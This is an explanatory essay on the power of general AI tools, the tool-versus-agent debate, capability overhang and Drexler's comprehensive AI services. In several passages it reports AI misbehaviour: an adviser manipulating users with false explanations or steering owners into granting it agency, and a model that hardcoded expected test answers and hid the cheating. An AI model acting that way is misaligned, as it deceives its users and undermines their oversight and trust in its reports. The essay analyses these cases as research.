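# How powerful general-purpose AI tools are, and what that means for forecasts of AI capability

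## What is in dispute about general AI tools

General-purpose AI systems can help with many kinds of work, such as writing, programming, translation and data analysis, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and then produce new text in response to requests. People disagree about how much these systems can do as tools. Some think forecasts of AI capability underestimate them, because the same model can do far more with better software around it, more computation and more skilful use. Others expect modest gains, because the systems still make mistakes, people still have to check the output, and organisations change slowly. Still others think the question will stop mattering because autonomous agents will replace tools.

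Some of the dispute is about facts, but much of it arises because people use words such as "tool", "powerful" and "overhang" to mean different things.

### Tools and agents

A tool AI answers, advises or designs, and leaves the decision to act to a person. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without approval at each step. A route planner is a tool in this sense because it shows the quickest way across a city and the driver decides whether to follow it. A self-driving car can use the same calculation, but it also steers and brakes without anyone approving each turn. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as the example when he coined the term "tool AI", according to *Tool AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong.

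The same language model can be used as a tool or as an agent. A programmer who asks the model for a correction and pastes it into the code is using it as a tool. If the programmer lets the model edit the files, run them and try again until the errors stop, it is working as an agent.

Much current practice mixes tool AI and agent AI. In *The Overhang*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for a film trailer for a forthcoming book. The system chose a 3D modelling program on its own, built an animated scene, wrote a script, added voices and music, and delivered the film 45 minutes later. Mollick picked the project and asked for further versions, but made none of the production decisions. The system acted as an agent during the job, while a person set the task and decided what to do with the result. One could cite the trailer as evidence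 of how powerful AI tools are, or as evidence that agents are already replacing them.

### Leverage and time horizon

Leverage is how much more an owner achieves with a tool than without it, for the same human effort. A translator who finishes ten pages a day alone and fifteen with an AI system, working equally hard, has a leverage of 1.5. Leverage varies with the person and the job, and it can drop below one. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a randomised study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, took 19 per cent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, a leverage of about 0.84. Those tools are now old, but the example shows that a capable system does not necessarily help the person using it.

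A time horizon, by contrast, describes the AI system apart from its owner. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers time human experts on tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time the humans needed, and find the task length at which that chance crosses 50 per cent.

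In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any public model was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. A one-hour time horizon means that a model fails about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. It does not mean that the model runs for an hour or saves the user an hour, since someone still has to check whether it succeeded. The tasks are also largely software tasks, and the horizon is shorter if the required success rate is 80 per cent.

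### Three claims in one

The statement that general AI tools are more powerful than people commonly assume combines three claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

One disputed claim is that a system that only advises can be very capable. A skeptic would argue that high ability depends on acting: running a test, seeing what happens, and trying something else. If so, the strongest systems will be agents, and a forecaster who uses the record of agents to predict the progress of tools will set dates too early, such as the year by which an AI adviser can plan a research project as well as a good scientist.

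Another claim is that existing models have abilities that nobody has elicited, or that hardly anyone uses. If a model can already do something that no tester has managed to get it to do, it gained that ability earlier than recorded. If an ability is known but little used, the date of its wide adoption is uncertain, because use could spread quickly without a new model.

The final claim is that owners get large real-world benefits from the ability they do use. This claim matters for forecasts of economic or strategic effects, such as how much a country's output will grow or how far ahead of its rivals a company can get.

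An AI tool can be very capable and fully used but still bring only a small gain. For example, a tool might design a promising drug in an afternoon, and every drug company might know this and use it to the full. If clinical trials still took years, patients and companies would wait almost as long as before. Conversely, firms have gained a great deal from spreadsheet programs, which nobody would call brilliant advisers.

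People often use test results, which are evidence of a tool's ability, to support predictions about the economy. OpenAI has a commercial reason to do the same, but its report for governments, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), acknowledges that greater capabilities do not by themselves raise productivity, and that people and companies first have to use the tools on real problems.

### Where "capability overhang" comes from

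The phrase in that report's title has changed meaning more than once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the older expression, "hardware overhang", for a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone writes the software. Many copies of the first such system would then be running almost immediately. In 2020 Andy Jones, in the forum post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, applied the word to systems that companies could build but had not thought worth building. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had cost an estimated $5 million in computation, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. They could easily have afforded a model a hundred times larger. Both uses of "overhang" referred to systems that did not exist yet.

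Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote instead about abilities inside models that people already had. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) commented on a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, which are weak or absent in small models and appear in larger ones. He pointed out that people knew of these only because somebody had built a test for each, so there were presumably others that nobody had thought to test for. In a better-known remark four months later, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of the true extent of the model's abilities. He called the first applications "the comparatively dumb ones" and expected people to discover the rest collectively over years. He said the same of harmful uses.

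Clark had not measured the missing ability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have, but there was a good precedent. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that adding the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer from a version of GPT-3, without retraining it, raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak notes that the original paper on step-by-step prompting appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and therefore doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before its release.

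By January 2026 OpenAI was using "capability overhang" for a different problem, the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical customers use them. Clark meant that developers themselves do not know what the model can do, but in OpenAI's version they know well enough and customers are behind. OpenAI's main evidence is that heavy users use about seven times as much of the model's reasoning effort as the typical subscriber. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its report that this comparison between two groups of users does not measure the most the tools can do.

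heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that more use would benefit OpenAI first of all, and that the company treats the quantity of reasoning a user consumes as if it were productivity. The objection is fair. A light user may simply have easier questions. Shallow use does show up in figures from elsewhere, however: The National quotes the Stanford AI Index, in which 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while the use of agents stayed in single digits in almost every function.

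OpenAI's own people also use "overhang" in different senses. George Osborne, who runs its programme for governments, uses it for the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else (Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*). OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) adds the extent to which the wider economy absorbs the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, compares what AI can do with the value that organisations capture from it. Her sense depends on the gains from AI, so a company could have a large overhang even if its staff used every feature every day.

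### The elicitation gap and the use gap

"Capability overhang" has two main meanings, which are clearer with separate names. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and the most it could be made to do. The use gap is the difference between what a model can do with known methods and what most users have it do. "Capability overhang" can then cover both, meaning ability that a model already has but people are not bringing out or using.

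Step-by-step prompting shows how an ability can move from the elicitation gap to the use gap. In 2021 it was part of the elicitation gap, and staff training would not have helped because no one could teach the method yet. Once researchers had published the method, anyone who still asked only for answers had a use gap that a short lesson would have closed. Discovery and engineering close the elicitation gap, while the use gap depends on factors such as price, habit, access to company data and whether the user has a problem hard enough to need the ability.

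The use gap is also easier to measure than the elicitation gap. Researchers can compare the best demonstrated results with surveys or usage records to measure the use gap, but they cannot observe the upper end of the elicitation gap. They learn that an elicitation gap existed only when someone finds a better method, and the improvement shows only its minimum size.

In practice, writers mix the elicitation gap and the use gap. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* reports that Satya Nadella speaks of a "model overhang" that people may unlock through new prompting techniques, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or finding the right uses. The first two address the elicitation gap, and the third addresses the use gap. Mollick writes that people barely use the abilities of existing models and often do not understand them well. For example,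 he did not know GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, the 3D modelling program, until it did. Whether this was an elicitation gap depends on whether anyone else knew, which can't be determined from his surprise alone.

Testers also do not always use the best known methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about the test set-up unless the researchers say how they drew the ability out. It cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models which fail a bare question without tools often succeed with better support. When a published test leaves out methods that engineers already know, the same missing ability counts towards both gaps, so a forecaster who adds the gaps together will count it twice.

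### How the human share limits the gain

Suppose both gaps closed tomorrow. The owner's gain would still depend on how much of the work the tool touches. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the underlying point about computers in 1967, and the formula now bears his name. If a tool speeds up a share p of a process by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

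Suppose a report takes five hours to draft, and a person needs another five to decide what it should say and to check it. A tool that drafts ten times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to five and a half, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A tool that drafts a hundred times as fast cuts it to just over five hours, a speed-up of 1.98 times. If a person's work takes up half the time in a process, no tool that speeds up the rest can more than double the overall speed.

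Much of the dispute over whether gains are modest or large is therefore about p. An owner can raise p by checking less, by checking only the parts where a mistake would be serious, or by leaving more decisions to the system, which starts to turn the tool into an agent. The law also assumes a fixed process and leaves out work that the owner would never have attempted alone. That omission may be large, since The National reports that 75 per cent of workers in an OpenAI survey said AI let them do tasks they previously could not do.

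## Whether a system that only advises can match one that acts

People have long disagreed about whether an owner has to turn a tool into an agent to get the best results. If a system that only advises can be just as capable, the only drawback of keeping a person in charge is the time that person takes.

### A program that reports instead of acting

The dispute began after donors repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky questioned one of the institute's supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype. They argued by telephone and then by email for about six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*).

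The Institute expected a very capable AI to pursue a goal in the world. Karnofsky saw no reason why the same system could not work out what to do and then simply tell somebody. He wrote the idea as a few lines of code, which amount to the following steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
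3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. After the last action, report the best one to the user.

The report would work like the route display in Google Maps. It would break the plan into parts and show what was likely to happen at each stage, and the user could then change the request. Karnofsky thought only the prediction in step 2 needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

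An agent would go through the same first three steps, then carry out the best action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that programmers can choose whether a system reports the action or carries it out, as long as the calculation is a separate step, as it is in most software. He concluded that a general AI in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent. In the emails, he had imagined the first owner of such a system using it to invent medicines and superweapons, or even to take control of the world, with people carrying out every action.

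Karnofsky also thought that tools should be our default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software already worked as tools. Google Search and the chess program Rybka made suggestions to people. IBM's Watson had answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its best candidate answers with a score for each. His view rested on the premise that intelligence consists of listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them, which he called an intuition he was not highly confident in.

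Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program, a loop that keeps asking for the best next step and carries it out. He added that rival owners would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that the loop would probably be easy to write, but he expected people to leave it out until they were very confident of its safety. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car as its driver was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

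By the end of their exchange, Karnofsky thought that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would use such a system. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's forecast as three conditions: the first general AI would be an adviser, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent.

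### What the sketch left out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the sketch left out four hard parts: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world well enough to predict what an action would do, finding a good plan without trying every possibility, and explaining the plan to the user. He called these "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they would work.

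Step 2 of the sketch searches for a plan by going through every possible action, which no computer can do for any sizeable problem. Even Google Maps does not compare every route. Yudkowsky pointed to the Rubik's Cube, where checking a solution is easy but finding the shortest one is very hard. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. The researchers did this by studying the structure of the puzzle, writing code and running it on a cluster of computers. An adviser that finds better plans than people do would have to do this kind of research itself.

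An adviser that writes and runs programs to reach an answer is less passive than Google Maps. It takes many steps that nobody approves individually, though a person still decides what to do with the answer.

Explaining the plan is also difficult, because the reasoning behind it can be too complex for people to follow or check. If someone asks a chess computer why it chose a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an adviser recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to work out whether the protein will fold as predicted. Telling the program to prefer understandable plans creates another problem. If it scores explanations by their results, it might choose a false one because believing it would lead the user to do the right thing.

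People can sometimes test a system's advice without following its reasoning. A laboratory can make a proposed protein and see how it folds, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A company's directors can't test a ten-year strategy this way, so they would have to either trust the system or ignore it.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for human approval before acting. Computers reassign memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and factory robots and trading programs operate without it. He argued that people notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. In his view, programmers leave people out whenever getting their advice is more trouble than it is worth, which he thought was more often than not. He allowed that a system that only advises might still turn out to be the right design.

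Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on the risks of AI, added in *Tools want to become agents* that a good adviser might recommend turning itself into an agent. He argues that the best plan makes good use of all the owner's resources, including the AI, so for almost any goal, a strong plan is to let the AI pursue it directly. The plan need not say so openly. It might make the AI an agent as a side effect, or lead the owner to consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so closely, that the AI in effect makes the decisions.

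A reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that continues forever. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. That is correct, but the argument assumes an adviser good enough to find the best plan. It therefore gives a reason to doubt that owners will keep such systems as advisers, but no reason to think that advisers are weak.

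Some readers expected the same outcome without any prompting from the AI. One thought systems naturally progress from answering questions to being tools to being agents, because people automate more and more of a process. Another asked how anyone would stop people from adding agency bit by bit when each addition seemed like a good idea at the time.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The fullest case against tools is in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will outcompete tools economically because waiting for people slows tools down. High-frequency trading programs, for example, buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second. By Amdahl's law, a human overseer limits how much a firm can gain from a faster program, and a rival that removes the overseer will trade first.

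Computer-assisted chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, shows how the person's contribution to the quality of decisions can shrink. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s the program did most of the playing, but people, not all of them grandmasters, still added much by choosing among its suggestions. Around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now mostly prepare opening moves before the game.

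Trading and chess suit Gwern's argument unusually well. In trading, a tiny delay can wipe out the whole profit, and in chess anyone can find out who is better by playing a few hundred games. But if a laboratory experiment takes six months and a scientist spends two days reviewing the AI's plan, cutting out the scientist would save about 1 per cent of the time.

A little arithmetic shows when a reviewer stops improving the answers. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

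e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, review lowers the error rate to 14 per cent. If the AI is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, review raises it to about 6 per cent. Reviewers may also get worse with time, since people who rely on a system lose the skill to check it. Gwern's example is drivers who follow satellite navigation.

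The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. A bank might put up with many needless corrections if the reviewer also stops one large payment to the wrong account. Gwern accepts that fear of rare disasters, along with legal rules, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places. But Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to remain, because people want a task done for them rather than advice on how to do it. A traveller, for example, would rather be taken to the destination than be given directions for driving there.

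### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will think better than tools, which matters more for forecasts of capability. A system learns and reasons better, he says, if it can choose what to compute, look up and try.

Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point to within one degree, somewhere in a range of 1,000 degrees. It needs on the order of a thousand test results if the temperatures are picked at random, but only about ten if it can choose each test itself, because it can start in the middle, see whether the material melts, and halve the range each time. Gwern cites a theoretical result that, on a simple problem, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

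AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that no human game contained. Gwern finds that acting brings similar benefits throughout machine learning, for example in networks that choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to keep computing, or which examples to learn from next.

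Yudkowsky had made a similar point before 2012, writing that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky's essay quotes the passage, and that part of the essay is also posted separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky called the passage vague, but Gwern's examples make the point more concrete.

However, much of this counts as agency only on a very broad definition. A network that focuses on one corner of a photograph has changed nothing in the world, and a person still decides what to do with its answer. AlphaGo acted during training, but its owner could use the finished program only to suggest moves. The examples do show that a strong adviser needs freedom to investigate, which may mean thinking for longer, searching the internet or running a test program without asking permission each time.

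Karnofsky had already allowed his tool to collect data through a fixed set of safe actions and to recommend collecting more. Its makers could also remove a human check once they knew that the step it covered worked as intended. If they removed enough of these checks, the tool would become something close to an agent.

A system that only advises is at a disadvantage on questions that require an experiment, such as whether customers will pay a higher price. An online shop's agent could try twenty prices in a day, while an adviser would have to ask a person to set each one. When each trial takes months, as with a new drug, asking a person adds little delay, and the difference almost disappears.

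Karnofsky moved towards Gwern's position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had changed his view on the risks of advanced AI. A longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards it receives, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. The new methods also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its conclusions, though he had expected this to be possible in general. He still saw potential in the tool approach, but now thought it more likely to prove infeasible.

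### The superset proof

Gwern offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to communicate and do nothing else. Where acting would not help, the agent just answers, and equals the tool. Where acting would help, it can do better. If T is the set of strategies that only give answers, and A is the set of strategies that may also act, then T lies inside A, and so

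best score in A ≥ best score in T

This is correct as a statement about the best strategies that exist, but developers get whatever strategy their training finds. A larger set of strategies is harder to search, so with the same data and computation they may get a worse agent than the tool they could have built. Gwern gives two of the conditions for avoiding this: the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and it has to look far enough ahead to benefit from its early experiments.

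The score also has to include everything the owner cares about. An agent that deletes last month's orders while repairing a company's database would get full marks on a test that scored only the repair. The tool and the agent must also have the same resources. A hospital might let an advisory tool read patient records but deny an agent access, which would give the tool more information.

A bigger problem is that the proof compares an agent with a tool on its own, when in practice a person acts on the tool's answers. An agent working alone can't necessarily do everything that the person and tool can do together. The person may know something that isn't in the data, or have the legal authority to sign a contract. In Gwern's own history of chess, people improved the programs' results for years before the people became a burden. Whether a person still adds something is therefore an empirical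 question, and the answer can differ between chess, medicine and law.

Even if every condition holds, the proof leaves open the possibility that tools and agents are equally intelligent, as Gwern acknowledges.

### The case for powerful tools

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave a reason to expect that a system that only advises can come close to matching one that acts. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Barak, 2023) starts from physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak cannot, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift, and the forklift needs no aims of its own. Language models could add to a person's intelligence in the same way. Developers use the vast majority of the computation behind a GPT model to teach it to continue text, and people can put a great many problems in that form.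 The model can then keep getting better at solving problems without becoming an agent.

Barak concedes that another AI can direct the model, and that a GPT model will play the part of an agent if instructed to. Gwern saw the same behavior in GPT-3 and found it worrying that a system trained only to predict text could imitate an agent so well. Both are pointing out that most of the ability is in the model, and that directing it at a goal takes comparatively little extra work. Barak's argument would be weaker if developers began using most of their computation to train models to act.

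The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a case for tools that does not depend on advisers performing as well as systems that act. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments prevent anyone from building AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Aguirre calls any AI without that combination "Tool AI". This category is wider than advisers because it includes narrow programs that act on their own, such as a bot that bids in auctions.

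Aguirre thinks that humanity would lose surprisingly little by relying on tools, because they would speed up the work of the nuclear physicists and medical researchers we already have. He doesn't estimate the loss, but he admits that curing all diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback. He accepts it because he expects people can control tools and doubts they could control the alternative.

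In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting a model's ability to plan, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either measure would also make the system a worse adviser, since plans and recommendations are much of what people want from one. In 2012 Karnofsky thought that AI would be a tool by default, whereas Aguirre relies on legal limits on computation and strict liability for developers to keep it a tool.

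### From chat to agents

General AI first arrived in roughly the form Karnofsky expected. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, answered questions and left people to act on the answers. A forum thread the following year, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, was about whose forecast had held up. One contributor thought that development was clearly heading towards agents by default and that avoiding building them would take coordination.

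By 2025 the large companies were advertising agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, collects their announcements. In January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that learn a task after a user demonstrates it once. Although the website argues against AI development, it attributes the interest in agents to the ordinary commercial pressures of user demand and investor excitement.

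By late 2026 agents were a mass-market product. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026), though that figure doesn't show how much they delegate to it.

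Programmers have delegated a great deal of work to AI. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. However, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

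Tallinn's forecast has held up best of the early ones. A modern agent is close to his "master" program. It is a model inside a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. He was also right that owners would not want their systems to wait for a person. The word "trivial" was too strong, since two years passed between ChatGPT's release and Altman's forecast that agents would soon be ready for work.

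Karnofsky was right that an adviser could come first and be very useful, and that people could separate working out an action from carrying it out. Programmers, for example, can still have a coding agent ask before each change. But he was wrong about how people would behave. They connected these systems to their email and bank cards long before anyone could show that this was very safe. He also expected a tool to show its reasoning openly. According to If Anyone Builds It, users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, found that it sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected, and sometimes hid the cheating, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about explanations.

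Yudkowsky and Gwern seem to have underestimated how much prediction alone could do. Gwern wrote that a tool AI "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps" and can only give its best guess from a fixed set of data. Language models' best guesses turned out to be good enough to write essays and working code, and the models picked up much of the understanding of users and the world that Yudkowsky had listed as missing. Gwern's economic forecast was more accurate, because companies built agents for the reasons the essay gave. In Armstrong's argument an adviser recommends building agents, but the companies did so without needing such a recommendation.

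Since tools and agents now run on the same models, a forecaster can predict what an adviser will be able to do from how agents have performed, as long as the adviser is allowed to search and run tests before it answers. The same forecast would be too optimistic on any problem that takes trial and error if the model had to answer from its training alone.

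## General ability from many combined AI services

The argument over tools and agents usually compares one adviser with one agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought a more likely alternative to both was many AI systems, each with a limited job, that can together do everything people expect of a general AI. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

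A service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns it in another language, and then stops. Some services, such as one that drives a car, act without approval, so the model includes both tools and agents with limited jobs. It does not need a single system that can do any kind of work, improves itself, and pursues open-ended goals in the world. Drexler calls such a system an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence".

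### How separate services add up to general ability

Drexler starts from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development. People work out methods, then use them to build, train and test a product. The finished product does not have to contain the tools used to make it. A translation program, for instance, does not need to be able to design translation programs.

AI development consists of many tasks, such as choosing a network design, collecting training data and testing the result. None of these tasks requires universal ability, so developers can automate them one at a time. By 2017, researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although a person still had to define the options to search.

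As automation spreads, better AI helps people build better AI. In Drexler's model, this feedback runs through the whole research process, rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself, as earlier writers had mostly imagined. He argues that AI research can eventually be fully automated, because if AI can eventually do any human task, it can also do the parts of AI research that people still do.

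Generality comes from the last step, when building new services is itself a service. If someone requests a task that no existing service can do, the development services build a new service that can. The collection can therefore acquire knowledge of chemistry, law or ancient Greek on request, without any single system having to know all three.

The collection also needs a way to send each job to the right place. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar ones have similar numbers. A common measure of how well a task q matches a service k is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

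similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. The job goes to the service that matches best or, if none matches well, to a service that builds new ones. The retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of matching to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

Building a service for one kind of job costs a lot, but developers can spread the cost over every use. If a service costs F to build and c to run each time, and clients use it N times, the average cost per use is

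F/N + c

If a service costs $1 million to build, that adds $1 to the cost of each use when it is used a million times, but $100,000 when it is used ten times. Combining many services therefore works best for common tasks, and works for rare ones only if services become cheap to build.

### A footbridge as an example

Drexler illustrates the model with engineering design. Suppose a city wants a footbridge. The work would go roughly like this:

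1. A conversational service discusses the bridge with the city's staff, looks at their sketches, and writes an informal description.
2. Another service turns the description into a technical specification, with a length, a load and a budget, and asks about anything missing, such as whether cyclists will use the bridge.
3. A search service proposes designs, and a testing service simulates and scores each one. They repeat this many times and save useful ideas in a library for later projects.
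4. The system presents the best designs with their costs, benefits and risks, and a person chooses.

Before the last step, the services can drop any design that is worse than another in one respect and no better in the rest. Suppose one bridge costs $4 million and lasts 60 years, a second costs $5 million and lasts 100, and a third costs $5 million and lasts 80. The services can drop the third because the second lasts longer for the same price. The city then has to decide whether 40 more years are worth another $1 million.

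Human engineers already divide design work in much the same way. Drexler points out that a single general agent would also have to do all these tasks, though out of sight.

Drexler also uses the example to answer Yudkowsky's worry that an adviser might mislead people to get a good result. Suppose a design is worth v to the city if built, and the city builds it with probability p. An adviser trained to maximise p × v can raise its score by exaggerating, because that raises p, but one trained to maximise v alone gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler admits that the market could undo this, since customers may prefer an adviser that tells them what they like to hear.

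### Why Drexler saw little need for a general agent

People pay for particular results, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and no single job needs every ability. Drexler adds that anyone able to build a self-improving general agent would first have AI that is good at building AI. He expects developers to use that AI straight away to produce ordinary services, so most of what the general agent could offer would already be available when it arrived. Services are also easier to test separately, and a developer can use one to check another's work for faults.

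Drexler argues that a single agent would be no simpler than separate services, because combining research, engineering and translation in one system hides their complexity without reducing it. That is true, but it shows only that services could do the same work as an agent, not which would be cheaper or better.

Gwern's case for agents is partly that human approval takes time. Drexler agrees about financial trading and missile defence, where he also expects AI to make the decisions, but he thinks people can keep control of basic AI research without slowing it. Approving every experiment delays the next one, but people can set the aims, judge the results or watch for danger while the research continues. If each experiment takes an hour and its approval takes another, a thousand experiments in a row take 2,000 hours. They take about 1,000 if the reviewer reads each result while the next experiment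 runs.

This suits basic research because a new training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone uses it in a product. Developing products takes more human involvement, but much of that is finding out what customers want, which Drexler counts as part of the job. His argument is weaker when research moves faster than people can review it. A reviewer who is 500 experiments behind may find a problem only after a lot of later work has come to depend on the flawed result.

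### What the model predicts

If Drexler is right, AI could reach a very high level in many fields before anyone builds a single autonomous system that is good at all of them, and even if nobody ever does. Suppose separate services match experts in contract law in 2028, chip design in 2030 and drug chemistry in 2032, but no single system can do all three unaided until 2037. A forecaster who expects large economic effects only from the single system would be up to nine years late.

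Drexler thought this mistake was already common. People who found self-improving agents far-fetched had become complacent about fast progress in general, even though such progress did not depend on these agents. He recommended tracking how much AI research has been automated, as an early sign that progress is about to speed up.

### Objections to building from parts

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He broadly accepts that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before one system surpasses people at nearly everything. This claim is the most important part of the model for forecasters. He doubts that the services would stay competitive with a unified system once one exists, or remain as limited as Drexler expected.

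Some work is hard to divide among separate services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how a service that understands ideas would pass all this to a service that writes essays. He also notes that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. It may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that learns new tasks quickly.

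Drexler answers that developers join parts that already work, rather than cutting up a complete mind. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines vision, planning and speech. He also compares services to the specialists in a company. Chemists and accountants need little of each other's knowledge, and a manager can coordinate them without most of it. But writing an essay is harder to divide among specialists than running a chemical company. One service could write the whole essay, and Drexler allows a service to have very broad knowledge, but such a service is already much of the way to the general system he wanted to do without.

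A related objection comes from the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system to go from raw input to final result and let it find its own intermediate steps. Ngo points out that this was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks, because people do not understand thinking well enough to design the best parts by hand. Other critics argued that a single system will outperform an assembled one on any particular task given enough data, computation and model size, but that harder tasks need more of all three. Assembled systems would therefore be the first to manage each new kind of difficult task, and single systems would later replace them.

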